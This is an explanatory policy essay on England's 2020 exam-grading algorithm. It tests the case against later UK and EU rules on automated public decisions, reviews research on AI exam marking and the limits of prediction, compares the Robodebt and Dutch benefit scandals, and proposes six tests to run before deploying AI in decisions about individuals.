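The complaint that a student's grade depended on their school applies to both methods. The model relied on the results of earlier students at the school, while CAGs and TAGs varied with how generous its teachers were. The complaint about private schools applies more strongly to teachers' grades, which gave those schools a larger lead at A and above than the model did. Teachers also relied on past results, and nobody can say how many individual grades they got wrong.

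But teachers' grades removed the model's least defensible results. A teacher could give Maya her A*, and did not have to fail the lowest-ranked student in a class because students in previous years had failed. The change also left England without a common standard between schools and between years.

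## Rules for automated public decisions, 2020 to 2026

Governments have since written several rules that could apply to a system like the one England used in 2020. The UK now has a standard form for describing public algorithms and a new law on automated decisions. The European Union's AI Act covers some uses in education, and Ofqual has decided how far exam boards may use AI to mark students' work. The English model is a good test case for these rules because its faults are well documented.

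### The public register of algorithms

The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) is a form on which public bodies describe how an algorithmic tool works, what it is for and how it affects decisions about citizens, and the government publishes the completed forms online. The standard was voluntary when it began in 2022. In February 2024 the government announced that central departments would have to use it. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024), published that December, defines which organisations and tools the requirement covers. The government only encourages other public bodies to complete the form, according to its *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies*.

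Departments did not comply at once. Elena Hess-Rheingans, the official responsible for getting them to adopt the standard, said in Open Government Partnership's *United Kingdom digital governance story* that agreeing something in a meeting "doesn't mean teams will immediately submit their ATRS records". By April 2026 the register held 125 records, according to *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, an article on the OECD's AI website. Departments had met a target to publish, by the end of 2025, a record of every tool they had identified as in scope by March of that year. But meeting the target doesn't show what share of the government's algorithms is on the register, because the target excluded the public bodies attached to departments and any tools that departments had not identified.

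The standard also covers tools that do not use AI. Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) lists records for the Met Office's weather-forecasting supercomputer and for a tool that helps inspectors choose which vehicle-testing garages to visit. The English model would therefore not have been exempt just because it was simple arithmetic. Ofqual, a government department not run by a minister, would probably have had to complete a record, but the exam boards that ran the calculations are not government bodies.

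A record would have added little to Ofqual's technical report, which was far more detailed than a standard form but came out on results day, 13 August 2020. The standard also allows bodies to withhold information that would help people to game a process. Ofqual could fairly have used this exemption until schools submitted their grades in June, but not afterwards. A record published in late June or July would have given critics several weeks to examine the method, if it had included the likely error rate. But the standard requires only a description, so Ofqual would not have had to let outside statisticians test the model or to answer their objections.

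### Solely automated decisions under the 2025 Act

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in the UK's version of the GDPR with four new articles, 22A to 22D. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that they took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions. The old article banned solely automated decisions with significant effects unless an exception applied, while the new ones generally allow them if the organisation provides safeguards. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as a person's ethnicity or health.

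A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), then the UK's data protection regulator, published a draft interpretation of this phrase in March 2026. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), which covers automated decision-making (ADM), the person involved must understand the system, consider the relevant evidence, and be able to review and change the decision before it takes effect. They must do this for every decision, so occasional spot checks are not enough. Designing the system or only entering the data does not count as meaningful involvement.

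Most of the English grades would probably fail this test, for much the same reasons as under the old Article 22. Teachers ranked their students before the boards ran the model and could not change the grades it produced. Grades for middle-sized groups, where the boards combined teachers' grades with the model's, would probably fail too, because nobody could overrule the combined grade for a particular student.

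The effect of the grades was clearly significant, and the ICO lists "awarding grades" among its examples. Ofqual's best argument would have been that the model made no decision. Under the draft guidance, a system that only applies a rule set by a human does not make its own decision. The ICO's example is a business that decides in advance which payment cards it will accept. Ofqual had also set all the rules in advance, and the boards' computers applied them.

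The comparison is weak, because the English model estimated what a student would have achieved, using their rank, their classmates' GCSEs and their school's past results. The model is closer to another of the ICO's examples, a lettings platform that uses a person's rental history and payment behaviour to decide whether they may rent a property. But people presumably wrote that platform's rules too. The draft doesn't make clear how complicated a rule must be before applying it counts as judging someone. A public body with a crude formula has an obvious reason to argue that its formula is too simple to count.

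If the grades were solely automated decisions, the Act would still have allowed them. The model used no data on ethnicity or health to set grades, so the stricter limits would not have applied. But each student would have been entitled to four safeguards, and England's original appeal rules fell well short of them:

| Safeguard in the 2025 Act | What England planned before the mock exam promise |
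|---|---|
| Information about the decision | The grade, and a technical report for the general public |
| A chance to make representations | None to the exam board, only a request to the school |
| Human intervention by the organisation responsible | Checks of the data and procedure, not of the student's work |
| A way to contest the decision | An appeal that only the school could make, on narrow grounds |

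Under the Act, Maya, the made-up student with A* work and a calculated A, could have asked her exam board directly for a person to reconsider her grade, which would have been an improvement. But the Act does not specify what evidence the reviewer must read, how strong a case the student must make or how quickly the reviewer must answer. Ministers may add these details through regulations, with Parliament's approval. Without them, a reviewer could have considered Maya's objection, decided that the school's past results were a sound basis for her grade and confirmed the A, perhaps after she had lost her university place.

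The official guidance is also unfinished. The consultation on the draft closed on 29 May 2026 (ICO, 2026). A new body, the Information Commission, took over the ICO's role and powers in September (DCMS, *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator*, 2026). In November, the Information Commission's paper on online advertising still described the guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

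Regulations that came into force on 12 May 2026 also require the regulator to write a code of practice on the subject, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026). The code must cover children's data (Digital Watch, *Data Protection Act regulations bring AI code requirement into force*). This is relevant to exams because most GCSE candidates are under 18.

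### Does the reform weaken a right?

Wiggin's *Automated Decision-Making* quotes the government as wanting a "more permissive framework". Supporters argue that many automated decisions are useful and routine, and that an organisation should not have to fit each one into a short list of exceptions. People can still object and ask for a human to intervene. The ICO describes this as "a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*.

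Critics say this weakens the right it replaces. Under a ban, the organisation has to justify itself before it acts, whereas a right of challenge requires the person affected to find out that a computer made the decision, understand it and complain. That is a lot to expect of a 16-year-old with a bad grade. The right of challenge also depends on organisations admitting that their decisions are automated. The ICO found that many employers who claimed to have people reviewing job applications did so inconsistently or superficially, according to Reed Smith's *ICO's AI code of practice on the horizon*. As a result, applicants didn't know they had anything to challenge.

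A right of challenge also needs someone to enforce it. Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026) reports that the regulator was threatened with legal action in June 2026 over claims it had ignored thousands of data protection complaints.

The events of 2020 give some support to both sides. The old ban was in force that summer but did not stop Ofqual, whose legal powers might have brought it within an exception anyway. The reform may therefore change less for public bodies with such powers than the move from a ban to a permission suggests. But because the ban might have applied, students' lawyers had a reason to question whether the model was lawful at all. Under the new law, they would mostly argue about the quality of the appeals.

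The critics' concern seems strongest about a power in Article 22D, which lets ministers make regulations, again with Parliament's approval, declaring that certain kinds of decision do or do not have meaningful human involvement. Ministers could use this power to protect people, for instance by ruling out token reviews. But if the power had existed in August 2020, the government could also have asked Parliament to declare that a teacher's ranking counted as meaningful human involvement. Students whose grades came from the model would then have lost all four safeguards, even though the boards would have calculated their grades in the same way.

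### The EU's high-risk category

The EU AI Act doesn't apply in England, but it does in Ireland, which used calculated grades in 2020. The Act classes certain uses of AI as "high-risk". In education, these include deciding admissions, evaluating what students have learned and detecting cheating in tests. Not every AI system used in education is high-risk, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) points out, but one that set school-leaving grades would very likely qualify.

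Developers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, document how the system works, achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and make human oversight possible. Public bodies will have to assess how such a system could affect fundamental rights before first using it. These duties would have addressed some of the problems in 2020, such as Ofqual's late accuracy figures and Scotland's late equality assessment.

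The EU AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law moved the date to 2 December 2027 for systems in areas such as education, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The delay is meant to ensure that the necessary standards and support are in place first, according to a summary by the European Parliament (2026), which approved the change by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions. If an EU country had to cancel its exams in summer 2027 and used AI to set grades, the high-risk duties would not yet be in force.

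Even after that date, the English model would probably not count as AI under the Act. The Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions, and its preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. People had chosen every step of the English model, including how to estimate figures from past results, such as the share of students with given GCSEs who went on to get an A, and what to do with those figures. A lawyer could still argue that using such estimates counts as inference.

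Rules that protect people only when a decision uses AI have a weakness. Students at a school with poor past results faced the same obstacle whether a neural network or a table of averages had produced their grades. Such rules could also impose heavy duties on a sophisticated model but none on a cruder, less accurate one. The UK's transparency standard and its law on automated decisions avoid this problem because neither depends on whether the system is AI.

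### Ofqual's rule on AI marking

Ofqual told exam boards in September 2023 that they may not use AI as the sole marker of students' work. Its rules define an assessor as "a person who undertakes marking or the review of marking", according to Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners' work*. In a policy paper, Ofqual (2024) gave further reasons, including possible bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency about how the AI awarded marks. It did not rule out using AI to support human markers and check their work.

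The ban still stands. Ofqual restated it in a January 2026 working paper, *Principles of AI use in marking*. On 16 July it updated its policy to describe how it will allow for innovation, but it wrote in its notice, which BATOD passed on in *Update to Ofqual's approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*, that "our regulatory approach remains the same".

England's 2020 model would not have broken this rule. The 2024 paper uses a UK government definition of AI as "adaptive" (able to go beyond its original purpose) and "autonomous" (able to make decisions without a person). The model arguably met the second condition for most students, but not the first. The paper adds that people sometimes mistake exam boards' statistical modelling for AI.

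The 2020 model also did not mark anything, because there was no work to mark. The rule bars an exam board from letting an AI system read Maya's chemistry paper and decide her mark, however well the system does this, but it would not have stopped the board from giving her a grade without reading any of her work. Ofqual can also amend its own rules, as it did in 2020 when it replaced exams with calculated grades.

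Meanwhile, AI is making it harder to trust some of the evidence that could replace a grading model. In Ofqual's *Letter to awarding organisations about artificial intelligence in non-exam assessments* (November 2026), Bauckham wrote that it was increasingly difficult to establish whether unsupervised work was entirely the student's own. Ofqual plans to propose changes to coursework in A level history and English. If exams were cancelled again, supervised mock exams would therefore be better evidence than essays written at home.

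### What would have happened on results day

None of these rules would have prohibited the English model, and probably none would have delayed the results. The 2025 Act might have changed the planning. Ofqual's lawyers would have had to consider, when it was drafting its appeal rules in May 2020, whether every student with a calculated grade could ask for a human review. If they had decided so, the exam boards would have had to plan for far more reviews than they could easily handle. Ministers might then have seen in spring how much human work a supposedly quick statistical solution required.

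Ofqual could just as easily have decided that teachers' rankings were enough human involvement. A student could have challenged this in court, but probably not in time to save a university place that August.

The rules also do not address the most important choice of 2020, Williamson's target for the distribution of grades. A transparency record could have described the target, and a reviewer could have corrected some of its consequences, but none of these rules requires a minister to publish the expected errors before setting such a target or to justify it to Parliament. The EU's duty to achieve "appropriate" accuracy comes closest, but it sets no minimum.

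## More capable AI in public decisions: which lessons carry over

The grading models of 2020 used averages, tables and ranked lists, so their lessons may not apply to AI systems that read essays. AI Incident Database's *Incident 78*, the entry on the International Baccalaureate's grades in a public catalogue of AI failures, includes a note that the algorithm "did not meet our definition of AI". A reader could conclude that the English model failed because it was crude, and that a better one would have given Maya, the made-up chemistry student, the A* her work deserved.

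That is right about some of the failures of 2020 and wrong about others:

| Failure in 2020 | Likely effect of a more capable model | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | None | Ministers still choose the target |
| Data | Smaller problem if students' work exists | AI can read work cheaply, but can't recover what nobody recorded |
| Individual error | Much smaller for some marking, a little smaller for prediction | Prediction depends mainly on what the system knows about the person |
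| Explanation | Possibly worse | People could recalculate the 2020 grades by hand |
| Appeal | Possibly worse | Reviewers may defer to a machine's harsh decision |
| Consent | Little | Accuracy doesn't settle who may decide, or on what evidence |

To return A level results to the 2019 level, any system, however capable, would have had to lower about 90,000 of the teachers' grades from A or above to B or below. A more capable system might have chosen more fairly which grades to lower, but only if it had evidence about the students.

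It is less clear whether the lesson about consent carries over. Students who objected to being judged on other people's results would have objected equally to a neural network that used those results. But a system that was right 95% of the time would give far fewer people a grievance, and many might accept it for that reason alone. Whether AI could be that accurate depends mostly on whether it is judging work a person has done or predicting how well they would do.

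### Marking work that exists

Language models, AI systems trained on large amounts of text, can now mark some exam answers about as consistently as examiners. *LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark* (Fox, Samra and Jung, 2026) tested commercial models on 32,534 answers to GCSE mock exams, including handwritten maths. Two examiners had independently marked every answer. The models received only the question, the mark scheme, the answer and a one-line instruction.

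The researchers measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa:

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}$$

Here $O_{ij}$ is the share of answers to which one marker gave $i$ marks and the other $j$. $E_{ij}$ is the share expected if the two markers' marks were unrelated. Kappa is 1 if the markers always give identical marks and 0 if they agree only as much as expected by chance. Because the formula squares the differences, a four-mark disagreement counts sixteen times as much as a one-mark disagreement.

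| Subject | Best model | Model with examiners | Examiners with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| English language | GPT-5.5 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Maths | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Sciences | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.74 | 0.69 |

A model can agree with examiners more than they agree with each other. If each examiner is a little harsh or generous in their own way, a model without those quirks will be closer to both of them than they are to one another.

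These results are impressive, but there are some reasons for caution. Fox and his co-authors work for Medly AI, and the answers came from the company's mock exams. The English figures are based on only eight questions, and choosing the best model in each subject after seeing the results makes the models look slightly better than they are. However, a smaller experiment also supports the findings. *LLM-as-Judge in Education* (2026) reports a concordance of 0.81 between GPT-5 and a human marker, where 1 again means identical marks.

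Results were much weaker for longer university work. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, had three models mark 761 psychology assignments from three British universities. The highest agreement with human markers, measured by kappa, was 0.62 at Cambridge, 0.42 at Nottingham and 0.35 at Manchester Metropolitan. No model or prompt was best at all three universities, and giving the models the university's full marking criteria did not make any of them more accurate.

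All three models also bunched their marks in the middle. When human markers put two assignments 10 marks apart, the models typically put them about three apart. On average, the models gave first-class work 11.9 marks fewer than the human markers did, and gave 11.6 more to work below 50. Some of this gap would appear even with a perfect marker, because some of the highest human marks were generous and some of the lowest were harsh. Such errors also spread the human marks out, so the comparison can't show exactly how much of the bunching came from the models.

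Exam boards could cope with marks that were only bunched together, since they set grade boundaries after marking and could move them closer together. Marks that put students in the wrong order are harder to fix. When Corsi and colleagues stretched the models' marks to match the spread of human marks, the average error grew because the stretching also enlarged the models' mistakes.

Asking several models for a second opinion was of limited help because they often made similar errors. All three erred in the same direction on 63.4% of assignments, compared with the 18.8% expected if their errors were independent. The true overlap is probably smaller, because all three models would look wrong together whenever the human marker was wrong. Still, a country that used one AI system for every school could end up with the same error in all of them, instead of the varied errors of thousands of teachers.

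The two studies differ in the kind of work marked, the models used and the detail of the marking instructions, so it is hard to say which difference matters most. Newer models may do better. For now, a good result on GCSE answers is weak evidence that AI can mark A level history essays well. *Principles of AI use in marking*, the Ofqual working paper, similarly finds no general case for AI marking in important exams and asks for evidence specific to each qualification.

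It also warns that agreement with human marks isn't enough, because a system can reach the right mark for the wrong reasons. Corsi and colleagues tested for this by measuring 33 features of each assignment, mostly linguistic, such as vocabulary and sentence structure. Human marks were reliably related to five of them, and the models' averaged marks to 20. Averaging makes such relationships easier to detect, which explains part of the difference, but the results still suggest that the models gave more credit for style than the human markers did.

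Bauckham (2026) argued in *Ofqual boss* that AI can't take over exam marking any time soon. But AI could help compare schools that grade strictly with schools that grade generously, a problem that England's current plan for cancelled exams leaves open. Schools now keep mock exam scripts, which AI could mark. If every A level entry in 2020 had come with two mock papers, there would have been about 1.4 million papers. At the prices Fox and colleagues report for GCSE papers, $1 to $120 per thousand, marking them all would have cost at most about $170,000.

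Longer A level papers would cost more, and schools set different mocks. But exam boards could use the AI marks to find schools whose teachers had marked generously or harshly, then send those schools' scripts to human examiners. Teachers' grades would then be checked against their current students' work instead of the school's past results. The ability to mark scripts is probably the improvement in AI since 2020 that would have helped most, provided the scripts existed.

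### Predicting work that does not exist

Prediction has improved much less. *Grade expectations* (2022) used the GCSE results of 238,898 students who took A levels in 2008 to predict their grades. A standard regression correctly predicted the total for a student's best three A levels in 27% of cases. A random forest, a machine learning method that combined the votes of 2,000 decision trees for each subject, was right in 26%. Teachers were right in 16% in an earlier study. Adding the student's sex, ethnicity, family background and type of school made almost no difference.

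A random forest is old technology by the standards of 2026. There is a more general reason to doubt that a cleverer method would have done much better with the same records. *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023) splits the expected squared error of a prediction into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-\hat f(x))^2 \mid x\big] = \operatorname{Var}(Y \mid x) + \big(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid x]-\hat f(x)\big)^2$$

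$Y$ is the actual result, $x$ is all the information the system has about the person, and $\hat f(x)$ is its prediction. The last term measures how far the prediction is from the average result of people with the same record, and a better model can reduce it to zero. The variance term measures how much those people's results differ from one another, and no model can reduce it without new information.

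Suppose 100 students have identical records, and 45 of them would get a B, 30 an A and 25 a C. The best prediction for each student is a B, which is wrong for 55 of them. Even a system of unlimited intelligence would do no better, because the records don't show which students would get which grade.

Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, tested this kind of prediction using survey data on American families from a child's birth to age nine. They predicted 484 facts about the child and family at 15, from school suspensions to household income, and trained up to 15,160 models for each. They measured accuracy with $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average for everyone. The median $R^2$ was 0.03, so the typical error was only about 1.5% smaller than from guessing the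 average every time. In the median case, the chosen model's $R^2$ was 0.01 higher than that of a regression on a single variable.

The survey analysis included only 2,121 families, and Cantrell and colleagues did not test the newest methods. Wolfram (2025), in *Large language models predict cognition and education*, is more optimistic. He used a language model to analyse essays of about 250 words in which 11-year-old British children, born in 1958, imagined their lives at 25. The essays predicted how far the children would get in education by age 33 almost as well as their teachers' assessments did ($R^2$ of 0.26 compared with 0.29). Essays, teachers' assessments and genetic data together reached 0.38.

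That is a real advance, but most of it came from better information. When Wolfram used only basic facts about the child and family, an ordinary regression reached 0.18 and a combination of machine learning methods reached 0.19. Even at 0.38, the typical error is only about a fifth smaller than it would be from predicting the average for everyone. Predictions this accurate may be useful for deciding which pupils to offer extra help, but they would be a poor basis for grades.

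Yan and Rahal (2024) argue in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* that no outcome should be called unpredictable, because one that looks random today may become predictable once researchers measure something new. Nobody can therefore know the ultimate limit of prediction. This seems right, and it means that the figures above are limits for particular records, not permanent ones. But a decision-maker in August can use only the records available at the time.

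More capable AI can therefore make predictions as accurate as the available information allows. It can also raise that limit by making new kinds of evidence usable, such as essays. For Maya, the most useful new evidence would have been her chemistry work, and a system that read it would have had little need to predict her grade from other students' results.

### Explaining and correcting a decision

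Anyone with the school's data could work out why the English model had failed the last student in a class, but *Principles of AI use in marking* says that even the experts who design language models can't readily explain why an input leads to an output, and that methods meant to reveal the reasons can mislead. A language model may also give the same answer a different mark on another day. When Corsi and colleagues had models mark 165 assignments five times each, the degree class stayed the same for 99.4% of assignments with the most stable model and 86.7% with the least stable.

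Knowing how an AI system works matters less when it marks work than when it makes predictions. If it gives an essay 12 out of 20, a teacher can read the essay and disagree without knowing how the system works. If it predicts that an applicant will drop out of university, no one can check the prediction this way because there is nothing comparable to read.

Human review is the usual safeguard, but it works less well when the reviewer sees the machine's answer first. Wonkhe's *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,339 Greek teachers saw a piece of work with a deliberately wrong mark. Researchers told some teachers that the mark came from a colleague and others that it came from AI. Teachers corrected overly generous marks equally in both groups, but they corrected overly harsh marks less when told the marks came from AI,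 leaving them 22% further from the right mark.

Appeals exist mainly to correct harsh decisions, so that works against students. A reviewer could instead mark the work without seeing the AI's mark, which Ofqual's paper says avoids the problem. But the paper also says that if a person properly reviews every answer there is "no efficiency gain". Reviewing only the disputed cases keeps most of the saving but risks missing errors that affect people who don't complain.

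### Systems that allocate places and money

The best-measured example of this trade-off comes from Denmark, though it is only a simulation. Most Danish university applicants compete on their average school grade, and some also ask for an assessment by admissions staff. In *Trading off performance and human oversight in algorithmic policy*, Nielsen, Raaschou-Pedersen and colleagues (2025) used past records to test whether algorithms could better identify the students who would finish their degrees.

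Each method's score is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen graduate above a randomly chosen dropout, so tossing a coin would score 50%. Average grades and choice of course together scored at most 64.6%. A simple regression that used more detail about the same students' grades scored 68.5%, and a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, scored 69.6%. Most of the improvement came from the regression, whose workings anyone could inspect.

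Nielsen and colleagues then simulated a 10% cut in places. Among students admitted on grades, those the algorithms would have rejected had completion rates at least 9.8 percentage points lower than those the existing ranking would have rejected. They estimated that even the simple model would eventually raise annual tax revenue by $86 million, and that the transformer would raise it by a further $31 million. Letting staff overrule the algorithm would cost about $15.6 million a year, because they would sometimes replace a prediction with a worse one. On these figures, human oversight would use up nearly a fifth of the simple model's benefit, which seems acceptable.

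Limited places create a harder problem. In 2020 Ofqual could promise that one student's successful appeal would not lower anyone else's grade, but a university with 100 places that admits one more applicant may have to turn another away. The algorithm would also still put about three in ten of those pairs in the wrong order, and some of the applicants it rejected would have graduated. Those applicants could object, as the English students did, that other people's results had determined what they were allowed to try.

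British departments already use AI in decisions about asylum and benefits. The Home Office has tried a language model that summarises asylum interviews for caseworkers. Its evaluation, published in 2025, found that the tool saved 23 minutes per case, but 9% of summaries were inaccurate or lacked references to the transcript. Caseworkers can check a summary against the interview, so the task is closer to marking an exam than to predicting a grade. The time saved doesn't show whether the asylum decisions were right, and it would shrink if caseworkers checked every summary fully.

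The Department for Work and Pensions uses machine learning to select requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, for staff to check for fraud. Its own analysis in 2024 found that the system selected people of some ages and nationalities significantly more often than others. Staff make the final decision, but someone wrongly selected may still wait longer for money they urgently need. Unlike a student who could compare their result with a teacher's grade, that person has no obvious way to tell that anything unusual has happened.

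### Why Robodebt lasted for years

Two benefit systems show how long bad automated decisions can go uncorrected. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015 and expanded in 2016, compared people's benefit claims with their annual income from tax records. It divided the annual figure evenly across 26 fortnights, although benefits depended on what a person had earned in each fortnight.

Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost their job and correctly claimed benefits for the other half. The scheme would assume they had earned A$1,000 every fortnight, even while unemployed, and demand money back. A more capable model would not have helped, because fortnightly earnings can't be worked out from an annual total. The government unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from more than 430,000 people before it stopped relying on averages in November 2019.

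In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and often reclaimed whole years of childcare benefit over small mistakes. From 2013 it used a model trained on past cases to select claims for checking, and one of the model's inputs was whether the parent was a Dutch citizen. Officials reviewed the selected claims but did not see why the model had selected them. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

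The UK's exam models lasted only days because their errors were easier to notice, check and reverse than Robodebt's, not because they did more harm. In England, all A level students got their results on the same morning, so journalists and politicians could see the pattern at once. Robodebt's letters arrived one at a time over several years, and many recipients assumed they had made a mistake. Students could also compare their calculated grade with their teacher's, whereas a person with an unexpected debt often had to find payslips from years before. Ministers already had a complete set of teachers' grades to use instead, but cancelling the benefit debts meant giving up expected savings and repaying money.

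Ireland is a rough check on this explanation. Its students also got their results on one day, but they couldn't see their schools' estimates for another week, and the government kept its model. Ireland's milder adjustment may also have helped the government keep it. Public sympathy probably mattered too, because students had schools and parents to speak for them, while people accused of benefit fraud had few allies.

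Governments could create some of these conditions on purpose. A benefits office can't make all its decisions on one day, but it could publish every month how many people a system had affected, how many had complained and how many decisions reviewers had overturned. It could also give each person figures to check against their own records. If every Robodebt letter had shown the earnings assumed for each fortnight, many recipients would have seen the mistake immediately. The office could also decide in advance what to do when a system fails, for instance pause recovery of all disputed debts. Some people who owed money would then pay late or not at all, but a wrongly accused person would not have to pay while waiting for a review.

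### Tests before deployment

The failures of 2020 suggest six tests for a public body that wants to use AI to make or shape decisions about individuals:

1. Estimate the wrong decisions before fixing the aim. The body should publish how many decisions will probably be wrong, by how much and in which direction, and a named minister should defend that number in public. Williamson set his target without such an estimate, and Ofqual published its accuracy figures on results day. The cost is some weeks of delay, and the chance that the minister drops the plan.

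2. Use the inputs that people will really supply. As Cambridge Assessment's *How reliable are component grades as predictors of qualification grades* notes, Ofqual assumed that teachers' rankings would match the real order of results. A proper trial would have teachers rank students before an ordinary summer's exams, which takes up to a year. In an emergency, analysts could add realistic mistakes to old rankings within days. The system passes if it still meets the error limit that the minister has defended.

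3. Test it everywhere it will operate and publish the worst result. Ofqual's most reassuring figure left out centres with fewer than 10 entries, and the AI marking results from Cambridge would have been a poor guide to those at Manchester Metropolitan. For AI marking of A levels, having two examiners each mark 200 scripts in 55 subjects would mean 22,000 extra markings.

4. Change one person's own evidence and see whether the decision changes. Analysts should invent an outstanding applicant from the least successful school or district and check that the applicant can get the best outcome. The English model would have failed this test as soon as someone entered Maya's case. Running it costs little, but every type of case that fails needs a human decision. In 2020 that might have meant 400 to 4,000 candidates at one exam board alone.

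5. Rehearse the appeals. Reviewers should decide a sample of cases from the person's own evidence, without seeing the machine's answer, and have the power to overrule it. The body should then check that it has enough reviewers to finish before the decision takes effect. England changed its appeal rules four times in ten days and never tested them. If 5% of A level grades had gone to appeal and each had taken half an hour, the exam boards would have needed about 18,000 hours of work, or 120 people for a month.

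6. Show the results to the people affected, ask whether they accept the system, and have an alternative ready if they don't. Ofqual consulted students before anyone could tell them how many grades would be wrong. The alternative is expensive because it has to exist before anyone needs it, like the mock exam scripts that English schools now store every year.
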